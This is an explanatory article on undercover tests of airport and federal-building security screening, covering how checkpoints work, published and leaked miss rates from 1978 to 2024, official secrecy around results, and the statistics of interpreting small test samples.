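# Undercover tests of airport security: why screening fails and why people trust it

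## What happens at an airport checkpoint, and what is an undercover test?

Airport screeners inspect passengers and their bags before a flight to keep weapons and explosives off the aircraft. Governments check how well screening works partly through covert tests, in which someone posing as an ordinary passenger tries to carry a test item past screeners who don't know they are being tested. US officials have run such tests since the 1970s, and screeners have often missed the items. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), now part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has been responsible for US airport screening since November 2001.

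Before a test, managers of the test programme notify very few people. They tell the airport's senior TSA official and the local police, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. The tester then joins the queue with a gun or a mock bomb, either on the body or in a bag, and goes through the same checks as everyone else. The team records a detection if the officers recognise the item and keep it out of the sterile area, the part of the airport beyond the checkpoint, and a miss if the tester walks through with it. Afterwards, the testers discuss the result with the officers and their supervisors. By law, an officer who failed must complete remedial training before doing that part of the job again.

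The results of these tests raise two questions that are easy to confuse: why the checks fail, and why people accept them anyway. Two ideas often come up in answer to the second. Authority bias is the tendency to give an authority's word or orders more weight than the evidence for its reliability warrants. Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to make them safer. Either might help explain why passengers queue patiently, but not why an officer looks at an X-ray image of a gun and lets the bag through. That depends on eyesight, attention, equipment and procedure.

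### From the queue to the gate

Screening starts before the passenger reaches the airport. A TSA programme called Secure Flight compares names with watchlists and lists of trusted travellers, and the airline prints the result on the boarding pass. Most people get standard screening. Members of PreCheck, a scheme for travellers the TSA has vetted, usually get lighter screening and can leave their laptops in their bags and their belts on. Someone who matches a watchlist gets more thorough screening, with a pat-down and a search of belongings whatever the machines show. The TSA also randomly picks some passengers for extra checks.

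The first step at a checkpoint is an identity check. Traditionally, an officer compared the passenger's face with the photograph on the ID, and the ID with the boarding pass. Machines now do much of this. TSA (2024) described a unit at Portland airport in Oregon that matches a live photograph to the one on the ID. An officer then verifies the match, and passengers may decline the photograph. The electronic gates that TSA (2025) introduced in Atlanta make the comparison "without the need for a human operator". The agency told ABC News, for a Good Morning America report on similar gates in Charlotte, that it moves officers from the ID desks to other posts in the checkpoint. Face matching is also spreading among PreCheck members, with a figure of 65 airports by spring 2026 according to WOGX's *TSA adding Touchless ID to speed up airport security lines* (2026).

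The next step is the search for objects, in which bags and passengers are screened separately. The TSA screens about 3.3 million carry-on bags a day, according to its passenger guide, *Security Screening*. With an ordinary X-ray machine, an officer watches the images and decides whether to stop the belt. Newer computed tomography (CT) scanners build a three-dimensional image. In a notice about the scanner at Pittsburgh, TSA (2020) explained that software checks this image for explosives while an officer rotates it on the screen and looks for threats. Under this arrangement, recognising a gun is still largely up to the officer. If a bag needs a closer look, an officer opens it.

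Meanwhile the passenger walks through a metal detector or a body scanner, which the TSA calls Advanced Imaging Technology. The metal detector responds only to metal, while the body scanner uses millimetre waves, a kind of radio wave, and can also pick up non-metallic objects under clothing. To protect privacy, the scanner's software discards the image of the passenger's body and marks the location of any suspicious object on the same generic outline for every passenger. This affects undercover tests because an officer at a body scanner, unlike one at an X-ray screen, has no image in which to notice something the software did not mark. If the software marks nothing, only the passenger's appearance or behaviour can prompt a second look.

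Most alarms come from harmless things, so an officer has to find the cause of each one. The officer usually pats down the person or searches the bag by hand, and can also swab for traces of explosive or run a chemical test on a powder. The machine mostly directs the officer's attention, and the officer decides whether the alarm has an innocent explanation and the person can go through. A test item can therefore pass either because no machine reacted to it or because a machine did and the officer's search failed to find it.

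Checked bags take a different route, with less human involvement at the start. Scanners screen about 1.3 million of them a day, measuring the physical characteristics of the contents and raising an alarm at anything that resembles an explosive. Most of these bags are never searched by hand.

### Detections, misses and false alarms

Discussions of how well screening works often use four terms, which are easier to tell apart with an example. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 10,000 bags pass through a checkpoint, ten of them contain a test item, and officers who search a flagged bag always find any test item in it.

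| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags with a test item | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless bags | 999 | 8,991 | 9,990 |
| All bags | 1,006 | 8,994 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is how often a threat, real or simulated, appears among everything screened. In this example it is ten bags in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. The miss rate is the share of test items that screening fails to stop, here three in ten, or 30 percent. The detection rate is the remaining 70 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that screening flags, here 999 out of 9,990, or 10 percent.

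Because prevalence is low, the officers in the example search 1,006 bags to find seven items, so about 143 of every 144 searches turn up nothing. Of the 8,994 bags that go through without a search, all but three are harmless, but 99.9 percent of all the bags were harmless before screening. A long run of uneventful days is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint is good at finding bombs. Bombs are far rarer in reality than in the table, since a prevalence of 0.1 percent would mean that the TSA faced some 3,300 dangerous carry-on bags every day.

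Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Officers could bring the miss rate in the example down to zero by searching every bag, but the false alarm rate would then be 100 percent and the queue would be very long. A covert test measures only the top row of the table. It can show how many test items got through, but not how many harmless travellers the same officers stopped.

Real tests do not assume that every search succeeds. According to GAO, the TSA counts a detection only if screening both recognises the item and keeps it out of the sterile area. If a body scanner marks the right spot but an officer clears the alarm, the test counts as a miss. To find out where such failures arise, the TSA in 2016 gave some of its testers a web form that divides screening into tasks, such as interpreting an X-ray image, and each task into smaller steps. For every miss, the testers enter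 the step that went wrong and what they think was the root cause.

### Who tests whom

Most of the testing that GAO examined in 2019 was the TSA testing itself, through two offices with different aims. The Inspection office looked for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including the officers, the machines and the written procedures. It ran 280 tests of one scenario at larger airports in fiscal year 2016. Security Operations tested only whether officers followed the existing procedures, but it ran far more tests. GAO analysed about 12,000 of them from fiscal year 2017 alone. Staff at the airports ran many of these with locally recruited testers, and teams from headquarters repeated some of the scenarios to check the local results. In July 2018 the TSA began to move all of this work into Inspection.

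To keep a test secret, Inspection's teams tell the airport's senior TSA official only immediately before they begin. They test several checkpoints at once and then leave, because once officers at one checkpoint know about a test, nothing can reliably stop the news from reaching the next. Testers prepare a story about the purpose of their trip, and they may not return to the same airport for a set period in case someone recognises them.

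The second tester is the DHS Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), the department's independent watchdog. Its investigators run their own covert tests as a red team, a group that tests a defence by acting as an attacker would. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015) covers tests of the body scanner, its software and the officers who resolve its alarms. The office's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) covers further checkpoint tests, and its *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) covers tests of checked baggage screening.

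GAO investigators have at times posed as passengers too, but GAO more regularly audits the TSA's testing. For the 2019 report, its staff watched 26 covert tests at five airports and compared the TSA's methods with federal standards. After an earlier audit in 2008, GAO recommended that the TSA document the causes of test failures.

Some airports use private contractors instead of federal employees to screen passengers. These contractors follow TSA procedures and face the same covert tests. In 2026, CBS News' *Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines airports join new TSA privatized security initiative* reported plans to hand passenger screening at those three airports to contractors, under continued TSA oversight.

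Elsewhere, the organizations that screen passengers and those that test the screening are often more separate. In the European Union, national authorities do most of the testing. A 2008 regulation requires each member state to run a quality control programme for aviation security, and European Commission inspectors make their own visits to check the states' work. In Canada, a public agency, CATSA, hires private firms to screen passengers, and inspectors from the regulator, Transport Canada, try to get test items past the screeners.

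### Why most results are secret

The US government withholds test results from the public either as classified national security secrets or as Sensitive Security Information, a lower category for unclassified material whose release could harm transport security. When GAO prepared its 2019 report, DHS treated detection rates and the weaknesses behind them as classified. Screening procedures, details of risk assessments and results for individual airports were Sensitive Security Information. GAO issued the full report in January 2019, then worked with DHS until April on a public version that omits the test results.

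The obvious argument for secrecy is that a list of what gets through, and where, would help anyone planning an attack. But secrecy also spares the agency embarrassment, and an outsider has no good way to tell which reason was decisive in a particular case.

The public summaries can disclose very little. The Inspector General's summary of the 2015 tests fits on one page and withholds the number of tests, the names of the airports and all the results. The 2017 summary discloses weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures but gives no figures, and the 2022 summary on checked baggage uses almost the same words. Findings about newer technology are also withheld. In October 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (Cope and Ladun, 2026). It quotes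 an audit's finding of a "significant weakness" in how the TSA's face matching protects passengers' privacy, but the audit's detailed findings are classified.

The numbers in public debate therefore come from leaks and testimony. ABC News reported the most famous one, a 95 percent failure rate in 2015. When Good Morning America covered the 2017 tests, an unnamed source familiar with the report compared the two years. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reported that John Roth, then Inspector General, told a House subcommittee that a round of poor results had not surprised the TSA, whose own tests had shown much the same. But a leaker chooses what to pass on, and a witness at an open hearing can describe a classified result only in general terms.

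Secrecy can also keep test findings from officials. After the Inspector General's red team tested checkpoints again in 2025, DHS classified a key finding as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, which drew on letters that House committee staff had received. The list included three members of Congress and seven DHS employees, but not the leadership of the TSA, which would have to fix the problem.

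## What have undercover tests of airport checkpoints found?

The oldest results are the easiest to find because US officials only began keeping results secret in 1997. Most later figures come from leaks, some of which include the number of tests and others only a percentage. Several important rounds of testing have no official public figure.

### The airlines' screeners

In 1973, after a wave of hijackings, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to screen every passenger and carry-on bag. Most airlines hired security companies to do the work, and the FAA checked the companies through compliance tests, in which an undercover agent carried a standard test object, such as a gun. If the screeners missed it, the FAA could fine the airline. By 2000, the maximum fine was $11,000. Agents also carried simulated bombs, which were harder to recognise, but the FAA regarded those tests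 as training and did not fine anyone for failing them.

In 1978, screeners missed 13 percent of the test objects in carry-on bags, according to a June 2000 report by GAO. The FAA and the airlines considered that rate "significant and alarming" at the time. The next public figure was higher, at about 20 percent. GAO reported in April 1987 that screeners had missed the object in 496 of 2,419 FAA tests at major airports. Detection rates ranged from 34 percent in the worst region to 99 percent in the best.

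By 2000 the FAA was treating its test results as Sensitive Security Information, so GAO put them in a separate, restricted report. The public version contains only the FAA's admission that detection was unsatisfactory and a comparison with another country, which GAO did not name. The FAA and that country's government had run a joint test using the same objects and procedures in both countries, and the foreign screeners found the objects at more than twice the American rate. Since the foreign rate could not exceed 100 percent, the American screeners must have found fewer than half of the objects.

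### What the FAA's red team reported

A second group of FAA testers got far worse results. The FAA set up this group, called the red team, in 1990 in response to the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. The team had four to eight members at a time. The Office of Special Counsel (2003), a federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints, explained in a letter to the president how the red team's tests differed from those of the FAA's field offices. Field staff enforced the rules on airlines and wanted to be fair, so they placed simulated bombs where an X-ray operator could easily see them. The red team tried to act as a real terrorist would.

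Two former members of the red team have talked publicly about its results. Steve Elson, an FAA security agent from 1992 to 1999, belonged to a team that got suspicious objects through nine times out of ten, according to Salon (2004). Bogdan Dzakovic, who became a team leader in 1995, told the national commission on the September 11 attacks that the team had breached security up to 90 percent of the time (*Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, 2003). He also said that in checkpoint tests at a number of US airports in 1998, the red team would find a detection rate of about 10 percent where an FAA field office had reported 90 percent, and at one airport about 3 percent. In *The Paul Revere Forum*, he gave similar figures, saying that guns and bombs got through at least 85 percent of the time in most cases, and 97 percent of the time at one airport.

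A fair amount of evidence supports these percentages, which come from a former employee in dispute with his agency. About a month after September 11, Dzakovic filed a whistleblower disclosure, which the Transportation Department's Inspector General investigated. According to the Office of Special Counsel, the investigators concluded that the red team had "consistently found and reported" high rates of test failure throughout its existence. Documents also support one of his exact figures. Dzakovic told the commission that in 1996 the team put 31 simulated bombs into checked baggage at a major European airport and that all 31 reached US aircraft. A letter from the FAA to the German authorities describes tests at Frankfurt in which screeners missed the first 13 devices. The FAA paused to give the airlines a chance to improve, but they missed another 18. It had planned 60 tests but stopped there.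 The Inspector General's investigators added that the FAA had expected this outcome and wanted evidence to persuade Congress to pay for better machines.

The evidence for some of Dzakovic's other claims was weaker. He said that in August 1999, after poor results with a new baggage scanner, his manager ordered the team to warn local FAA offices before testing it. He said screeners then scored 100 percent on his next two missions. The investigators confirmed the order but found that the overall failure rate rose slightly after it. They also found gross mismanagement of the programme, but no deliberate suppression of its results. FAA headquarters received the team's reports but did not track whether anybody fixed the problems they described.

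### From September 11 to the leaks of 2006 and 2007

After the attacks, President Bush ordered the same Inspector General, Kenneth Mead, to run undercover tests. His investigators tested checkpoints at 32 airports while security was supposedly at its tightest. Screeners missed 70 percent of the knives, 60 percent of the simulated explosives and 30 percent of the guns, according to an anonymous source in AccessWDUN's *Guns and knives got through airport checkpoints after Sept. 11, inspector says* (2002). USA Today broke the story, using a confidential memo. Its reporter, Morrison, reported 783 checkpoint tests between November 2001 and early February 2002.

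The TSA took charge of screening that February, at first supervising the security companies' existing staff. In June it ran 387 tests of its own, again at 32 airports, and screeners missed 24 percent of the fake weapons and bombs. That rate was much lower than in Mead's tests, but The Independent reported that the TSA had told its testers to do as little as possible to conceal the items. The 24 percent is therefore closer to a measure of how often screeners overlooked items that were barely hidden. At Los Angeles the rate was 41 percent, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Airport Security Flaws Bring Criticism*. These results also reached the public through USA Today, but this time GAO backed them up, telling Congress later in 2002 that screeners at 32 of the largest airports had failed almost a quarter of the TSA's tests.

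Two sets of TSA test results from Newark airport in New Jersey have leaked. Screeners failed 81 of 327 tests, or 24.8 percent, between June and September of one of the agency's first years, according to inspection reports that the Star-Ledger newspaper obtained and SecurityInfoWatch summarised. On 19 October 2006, they failed 20 of 22 tests across the airport's three terminals, according to federal security officials who spoke anonymously. The Seattle Times' *Airport screeners fail to see most test bombs* (2006) quotes one of them: "We just totally missed everything." The official said that screeners had also skipped required steps and that supervisors had failed to monitor them. The airport's federal security director did not dispute the result and said that training was the way to improve. The TSA then investigated the leak. A spokeswoman said in AviationPros' *Feds Probe Leak of Airport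 Screeners' Test Results* that an investigation was standard after such a disclosure.

A year later USA Today obtained a classified TSA report on tests in 2006 at three airports, which the TSA had chosen as case studies for the whole system. Screeners at Los Angeles missed about 75 percent of simulated explosives and bomb parts in about 70 tests, according to Frank's *Most fake bombs missed by screeners*. They missed about 60 percent in about 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare, and about 20 percent in about 145 tests at San Francisco, where a private company did the screening. The headline is accurate for Los Angeles and Chicago but not for the three airports combined. Half of the tests took place at San Francisco, and the percentages imply that screeners missed roughly 125 of 290 items overall, or a little over 40 percent.

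The TSA accepted the failure rates but objected to the conclusion drawn from them. A spokeswoman called the Los Angeles and Chicago rates "somewhat misleading" because screeners had since improved. Kip Hawley, then head of the agency, had told a House hearing that failure rates were high because the tests had become harder. He said testers used to carry complete fake bombs but now carried small components, some the size of a pen cap.

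Other tests from these years have no public miss rate. In November 2007 GAO released video of devices that its own investigators had got through checkpoints. GAO had not chosen the 19 airports they visited as a representative sample, so the tests showed that devices could get through but not how often they would. GAO also analysed the TSA's database of national covert tests from September 2002 to June 2007. Testers had found weaknesses at airports of all sizes, according to GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008), but the results themselves are classified.

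### The Inspector General's tests, 2011 to 2017

*Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) reports that the DHS Inspector General's office carried out eight covert testing audits of passenger and baggage screening between 2004 and mid-2016. One audit in 2011 covered the body scanners then in use. John Roth, Inspector General from 2014 to 2017, later said that it was much broader than the 2015 tests and also found "significant vulnerabilities". The number of tests and the miss rate are not public.

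The best-known result came out on 1 June 2015. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, citing officials who had reportedly been briefed on a recent Inspector General's report. That is a failure rate of 96 percent, which ABC News gave as 95. In the story's one example, a tester set off a metal detector and an officer then failed to find the fake bomb in a pat-down. DHS did not deny the figures and said that Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson had ordered changes as soon as he heard the first findings.

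Nearly four months later, on 29 September, Roth described the same tests to a Senate subcommittee as far as classification allowed. His account, *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015), differs from the leaked one in two respects. ABC News had reported failures at "dozens" of the busiest airports, while Roth said his office had tested eight airports of different sizes, some with private screeners. His number is surely the right one, since he ran the office. ABC News also attributed the tests to red teams that set out to beat the system. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, had called such testers "super terrorists" because they knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. But Roth said his testers were auditors without special knowledge or training.

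Roth neither confirmed nor disputed the 67 failures. He called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across every airport. The tests covered the whole checkpoint under real conditions, and the failures involved technology, TSA procedures and human error. "We found layers of security simply missing," he told the senators. The subcommittee's chairman acknowledged the leak. *Hoeven Holds Oversight Hearing on TSA to Address Security Lapses* (Office of Senator John Hoeven, 2015) presents the hearing as a response to the leak but doesn't endorse any number. The leaked total fits what Roth said about consistency. If screeners detected only three items at eight airports, they found nothing at five or more of those airports.

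The office tested checkpoints again, at 20 airports, for a report of September 2017. It found the same kinds of weakness as in 2015 and made eight recommendations. The TSA agreed with all of them and had completed one by June 2019, according to a senior official's testimony, *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* (Bumgardner, 2019).

There is no official miss rate for 2017. The often-quoted figure of 80 percent comes from an exchange between ABC News and one unnamed source, reported in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017). The source had said that screening failed more than half the time. When ABC News asked whether the failure rate was 80 percent, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." So the reporters suggested the number, and the reply could cover anything from perhaps 70 to 90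 percent. The same source called the result an improvement on 2015.

The 2025 audit is the Inspector General's next known round of checkpoint tests. A key finding is secret, so the audit gives no miss rate to compare with those of 2015 and 2017.

### Airports in Germany

Few results from other countries have been published, and the most detailed come from Germany. Testers at Frankfurt, the country's largest airport, got prohibited items past security in 45 of 123 attempts (37 percent) over three months in early 2006, according to a Der Spiegel story that AviationPros' *German Airport Security Faulty?* summarises. Der Spiegel counted 367 tests in the first half of that year, though, and these three months were especially bad.

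In December 2014 the newspaper Bild am Sonntag published details of a leaked report on tests at Frankfurt airport by European Commission inspectors. The inspectors had carried weapons and other dangerous items through security in half of their attempts, according to DW's *Unnerving security deficits uncovered at Frankfurt Airport* (2014). Neither the newspaper nor the Commission gave the number of attempts. The inspectors blamed poor training by the security contractor. Staff at the X-ray machines did not know how to read the images, according to The Local's *Security tests find holes at Frankfurt airport* (2014). The Commission declined to comment on the report, but the airport's operator announced that it was retraining 2,500 workers.

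In 2016, the broadcaster WDR obtained leaked results of 24 tests that EU inspectors had run at Cologne-Bonn airport between 8 and 11 February. Schuster (2016) reported in *Cologne airport fails security, privatization blamed* that staff missed six of the items in the 12 tests they had no warning of, and nine in the 12 they knew were coming. With so few tests, the difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that a warning makes screeners worse. But staff missed most of the items even when they expected a test, so inattention is unlikely to be the whole problem.

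Klaus Wedekind, the managing director responsible for the Cologne screeners, told The Local that the result surprised him because police tests had shown "the very high performance of our employees". He may have been sincere. The FAA's field offices and its red team had disagreed in the same way in 1998.

### Guards at federal buildings

Guards also miss test items outside airports. In early 2024, GAO investigators tried to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into 14 US federal buildings that the public visits, such as tax and social security offices. The item was in a bag each time, and contract guards missed it in 13 of 27 attempts. *Federal Facility Security* (Marroni, 2024) reports the preliminary findings, and GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports the full results of the same tests.

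GAO acknowledged that 14 buildings are too few to represent all those with contract guards. But the Federal Protective Service, the DHS agency that oversees the guards, had run many more tests. GAO found usable records of 488 of them from fiscal years 2020 to 2023, and guards had missed the item in about half. During the same four years, guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items on real visitors. Guards can therefore find many items and still miss about half of those used in tests, though agencies like to publish such totals as evidence that screening works.

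GAO investigators also carried a multi-tool with a prohibited blade into 30 locations at medical centres for military veterans without being stopped at any of them, according to Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze* (2026). Only two of the locations had a metal detector. One was not in use, and at the other, officers did nothing when the alarm went off. These tests mostly measured the absence of screening, so they are a poor comparison for an airport.

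The contract guards at the federal buildings are a better comparison, since they do search visitors' bags. Their task was simpler than that of airport screeners in one way, because the test items were ordinary objects rather than disguised bomb parts.

### The results side by side

The table lists the main results, with percentages rounded. A dash means that no number is public.

| Date of tests | Tester and place | Tests | Missed | How the result became public |
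|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | FAA, US airports, carry-on bags | – | 13% | GAO report |
| Reported in 1987 | FAA, major US airports | 2,419 | 20% | GAO report |
| 1998 | FAA red team, US airports | – | 85% or more in most cases | Account by Dzakovic |
| Nov 2001 to Feb 2002 | Transportation Department Inspector General, 32 airports | 783 | Knives 70%, explosives 60%, guns 30% | Leak to USA Today |
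| June 2002 | TSA, 32 airports | 387 | 24% | Leak to USA Today, then GAO testimony |
| 2006 | TSA, Los Angeles | About 70 | 75% | Leak to USA Today |
| 2006 | TSA, Chicago O'Hare | About 75 | 60% | Same leak |
| 2006 | TSA, San Francisco | About 145 | 20% | Same leak |
| October 2006 | TSA, Newark | 22 | 91% | Anonymous officials |
| Early 2006 | Frankfurt | 123 | 37% | Der Spiegel |
| 2011 | DHS Inspector General, body scanners | – | – | Summary without figures |
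| Reported in 2014 | European Commission, Frankfurt | – | About 50% | Leak to Bild am Sonntag |
| 2015 | DHS Inspector General, eight airports | 70 | 96% | Officials who spoke to ABC News |
| February 2016 | EU inspectors, Cologne-Bonn | 24 | 50% without warning, 75% with | Leak to WDR |
| 2017 | DHS Inspector General, 20 airports | – | More than half, perhaps about 80% | Unnamed source, ABC News |
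| 2024 | GAO, 14 US federal buildings | 27 | 48% | GAO report |

### Why the figures do not form a trend line

Several agencies in two countries have tested private and federal screeners over four decades, and every miss rate in the table is in double figures. The lowest, 13 percent, was for standard objects in carry-on bags, and even that alarmed the people in charge. It is hard to blame all of these results on one bad airport, one contractor or one hostile tester.

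The tests changed along with the screeners, so the rise in the "Missed" column from 13 percent in 1978 to 96 percent in 2015 is not reliable evidence that screening got worse. In 2000, GAO found that the FAA had made the mistake of comparing results from different tests. The FAA had an annual goal for detecting dangerous objects in carry-on bags, and it measured progress by combining tests that used standard objects with tests that used simulated bombs, which were harder to detect. In 1999 it ran more of the easy tests and fewer of the hard ones than in 1998. The combined detection rate went up and the FAA reported progress, but according to GAO there had been none.

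For example, suppose that screeners find 80 percent of guns and 40 percent of simulated bombs, and that these rates stay the same from one year to the next. If half of the first year's tests use guns and half use bombs, the combined detection rate is 60 percent. If four-fifths of the second year's tests use guns, with the rest using bombs, the combined rate rises to 72 percent. GAO asked the FAA to set a separate goal for each kind of object. The FAA agreed with the intent but refused, saying that the Transportation Department was trying to limit its number of goals.

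Hawley defended the TSA in 2007 with the same argument in reverse: if testers switch from whole bombs to small components, the miss rate can rise even while screeners improve. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders don't have the data to check whether harder tests explain all of the rise or only part of it. But the 1998 results suggest the effect can be very large. If Dzakovic's account is right, the FAA's two groups of testers got detection rates of about 90 percent and 10 percent at the same airports. That difference of about 80 points between two testing methods is nearly as large as the range of miss rates in the table.

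Results also depend on which airports are tested. In 2006 the miss rate at Los Angeles was almost four times the rate at San Francisco, so a round of tests that included only one of them would have given a different national picture. Comparing results from the same airport over time avoids this problem, but not the others. When the Commission's results for Frankfurt came out, journalists concluded that security there had got worse by comparing them with a 2006 figure that came from different testers and covered the worst three months of a longer series.

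Leaks also determine which results the public sees. In 2007 the TSA said it was running covert tests every day at every US airport, which would be many thousands a year, but the leaked figures for 2006 cover about 300. Few people risk their jobs to leak good results. San Francisco's good result came out only because it was in the same report as two bad ones.

The closest thing to an official statement about change over time concerns checked baggage. The DHS Inspector General ran covert tests for reports in 2009 and 2014 and concluded that screening had not improved, although the TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training. For checkpoints, the best comparison is between 2015 and 2017, when the same office tested the same kind of screening. The failure rate may well have fallen from 96 percent to around 80, and the source who knew the 2017 report thought it had. But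 the first figure comes from officials who had heard a briefing and the second from a reporter's guess, and the tests covered eight airports in 2015 and 20 in 2017.

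## How much does a failure rate from an undercover test tell us?

In 2015, screeners missed 67 items in 70 tests by the Inspector General's auditors at eight airports. If the auditors had repeated the tests at the same airports, the number would probably have been different, because it depends partly on luck, such as which officer is on duty and how carefully that officer looks. Any miss rate from a limited number of tests is therefore an estimate of the long-run rate. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate 95 percent of the time.

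The Wilson interval is a standard version that works well for rates near 0 or 100 percent. If the true miss rate is p, the rate in n tests varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The interval contains every value of p within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed rate, with the standard deviation calculated from that value of p. For 67 misses in 70 tests, it runs from about 88 to 98.5 percent. For the 496 misses in 2,419 FAA tests that GAO reported in 1987, it runs from about 19 to 22 percent.

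The FAA's figure is more precise, but 70 tests were enough to show that screening was failing badly in 2015. If officers had been finding half of such items, the chance of three or fewer detections in 70 independent tests would have been about one in 20 quadrillion.

The table gives intervals for some of the other results. Those for Los Angeles, Chicago and San Francisco are approximate because Frank gave rounded figures.

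| Tests | Number | Miss rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, reported in 1987 | 2,419 | 20.5% | 19–22% |
| TSA, San Francisco, 2006 | About 145 | 20% | 14–27% |
| TSA, Chicago O'Hare, 2006 | About 75 | 60% | 49–70% |
| TSA, Los Angeles, 2006 | About 70 | 75% | 64–84% |
| TSA, Newark, October 2006 | 22 | 91% | 72–97% |
| DHS Inspector General, 2015 | 70 | 96% | 88–98.5% |
| EU inspectors, Cologne-Bonn, no warning, 2016 | 12 | 50% | 25–75% |

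These calculations treat the tests as independent, which is not quite right because officers at one airport share managers, training and machines. If the 70 tests of 2015 gave only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 84 to 99 percent.

The intervals allow for chance but not for how testers chose the airports, which is a more serious limitation. In 2008 GAO called the TSA's national test results "only a snapshot" and said they could not measure performance, because the TSA had not used probability sampling, in which every airport has a known chance of selection. According to GAO's 2019 report, the TSA's Inspection office has since started to pick airports at random and gives a confidence interval with each detection rate. It also writes its rules for excluding data before testing begins, so that nobody can discard awkward results afterwards.

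### Why a good score takes so many tests

It takes far more tests to show that a checkpoint is good than to show that it is bad. Suppose officers miss 1 percent of test items. The chance that they detect all n items is 0.99 to the power n, which first falls below 5 percent when n is 299. So it takes about 300 detections without a miss to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 percent. With one miss, it takes about 470 tests. As a rough rule, the true miss rate after a perfect run could be as high as 3 divided by the number of tests, so 100 detections out of 100 only rule out rates above 3 percent.

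Few published rounds of testing are big enough. Inspection's 280 tests of one scenario in fiscal year 2016 would have been slightly too few even if screeners had passed every one, and they covered only that scenario.

Results for single airports are weaker still. In April 2007 the TSA began a local testing programme, the Aviation Screening Assessment Program, and ran 1,600 tests in each of three groups of airports over six months. That averages 59 tests at each of the 27 airports in the top category, 29 at each of the next 55, and only four at each of the other 369. Officers who find all four items in four tests could still miss about 50 percent of items in the long run. The TSA recognised the problem and told GAO that it would not use the results to rate individual airports or officers.

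### Tests that screeners saw coming

The TSA had plenty of tests nationwide. In *Oral Testimony of Administrator Kip Hawley on Covert Testing*, Hawley (2007) said that 2,500 tests a day used bomb components. But more tests only reduce the effect of chance. If screeners know that a test is coming, thousands of tests will precisely measure how they perform when warned, which may differ from how they usually perform.

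The TSA found evidence of this in 2015, when it hired a contractor to repeat its local programme's tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse against the contractor's testers than they had against local TSA staff, though the size of the difference is classified. GAO reported in 2016 that the TSA had concluded its earlier results were unreliable and had probably made screeners look better than they were.

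TSA officials were already suspicious because some airports had much higher detection rates than others on the same tests. The most likely explanation is that screeners recognised the testers. At seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers the screeners didn't know. One small airport used new hires, members of the National Guard and staff from the FAA and the FBI. In *How Not to Red Team*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko added that testers may look or behave like government employees in the queue. Some may also feel a professional bond with the screeners and unconsciously want them to succeed.

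The difference shrank over the next six months of contractor tests. The TSA attributed this to better communication with the officials who ran security at each airport. Those officials also knew by then that somebody was checking their results.

Teams from TSA headquarters later took over the contractor's role, and GAO compared their results with those of the airport teams, using the roughly 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. The TSA expected both kinds of team to get similar detection rates and had set a secret limit on the difference. For checked baggage, the difference stayed within the limit. At checkpoints, the headquarters teams got lower detection rates in all three six-month periods, and the difference exceeded the limit each time, although it had generally narrowed by 2018.

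GAO's staff saw how a local test could lose its secrecy. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint while they took place, and local staff said this was routine. At another, an officer said that officers often knew about a test because the airport used the same bag every time. Officers passed all three local tests that GAO watched, but had "numerous failures" in the 19 headquarters tests.

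GAO's comparison included local tests at small airports, which headquarters teams rarely visited, so differences between airports may account for part of the gap. The contractor's tests avoided this problem because they took place at airports that also had local results. Local detection rates were higher in both comparisons, so they were almost certainly too high. Yet the TSA reported them every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, as a measure of screener performance. In October 2018 it told the office that it was reviewing the measure.

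### The e-mail of April 2006

Warnings can also travel between airports. On 24 April 2006, auditors from the DHS Inspector General's office began a series of covert tests at 14 airports. Four days later, when they had reached the third airport, a TSA communications office called NetHub e-mailed a "Notice of Possible Security Test" to 388 TSA employees. It described one of the testers and their methods.

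The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) traced the information to airline security staff, who had passed it to the TSA. A senior TSA official recalled the e-mail within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had received it, including four at airports still on the auditors' list. Nobody at the TSA told the auditors, so they had no chance to change their testers or methods for the remaining 11 airports.

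In November 2007, while the investigation was still going on, Hawley told a House committee, "There is no tip off and no cheating." The TSA later argued that the NetHub duty officer had feared the testers were impostors. The Inspector General found this hard to believe, since nobody had alerted the FBI or the TSA's own intelligence staff. But the investigation did not establish that the e-mail changed any results. The tests also mainly examined access to secure areas, which airlines and airports control, so the episode is weak evidence about results at checkpoints.

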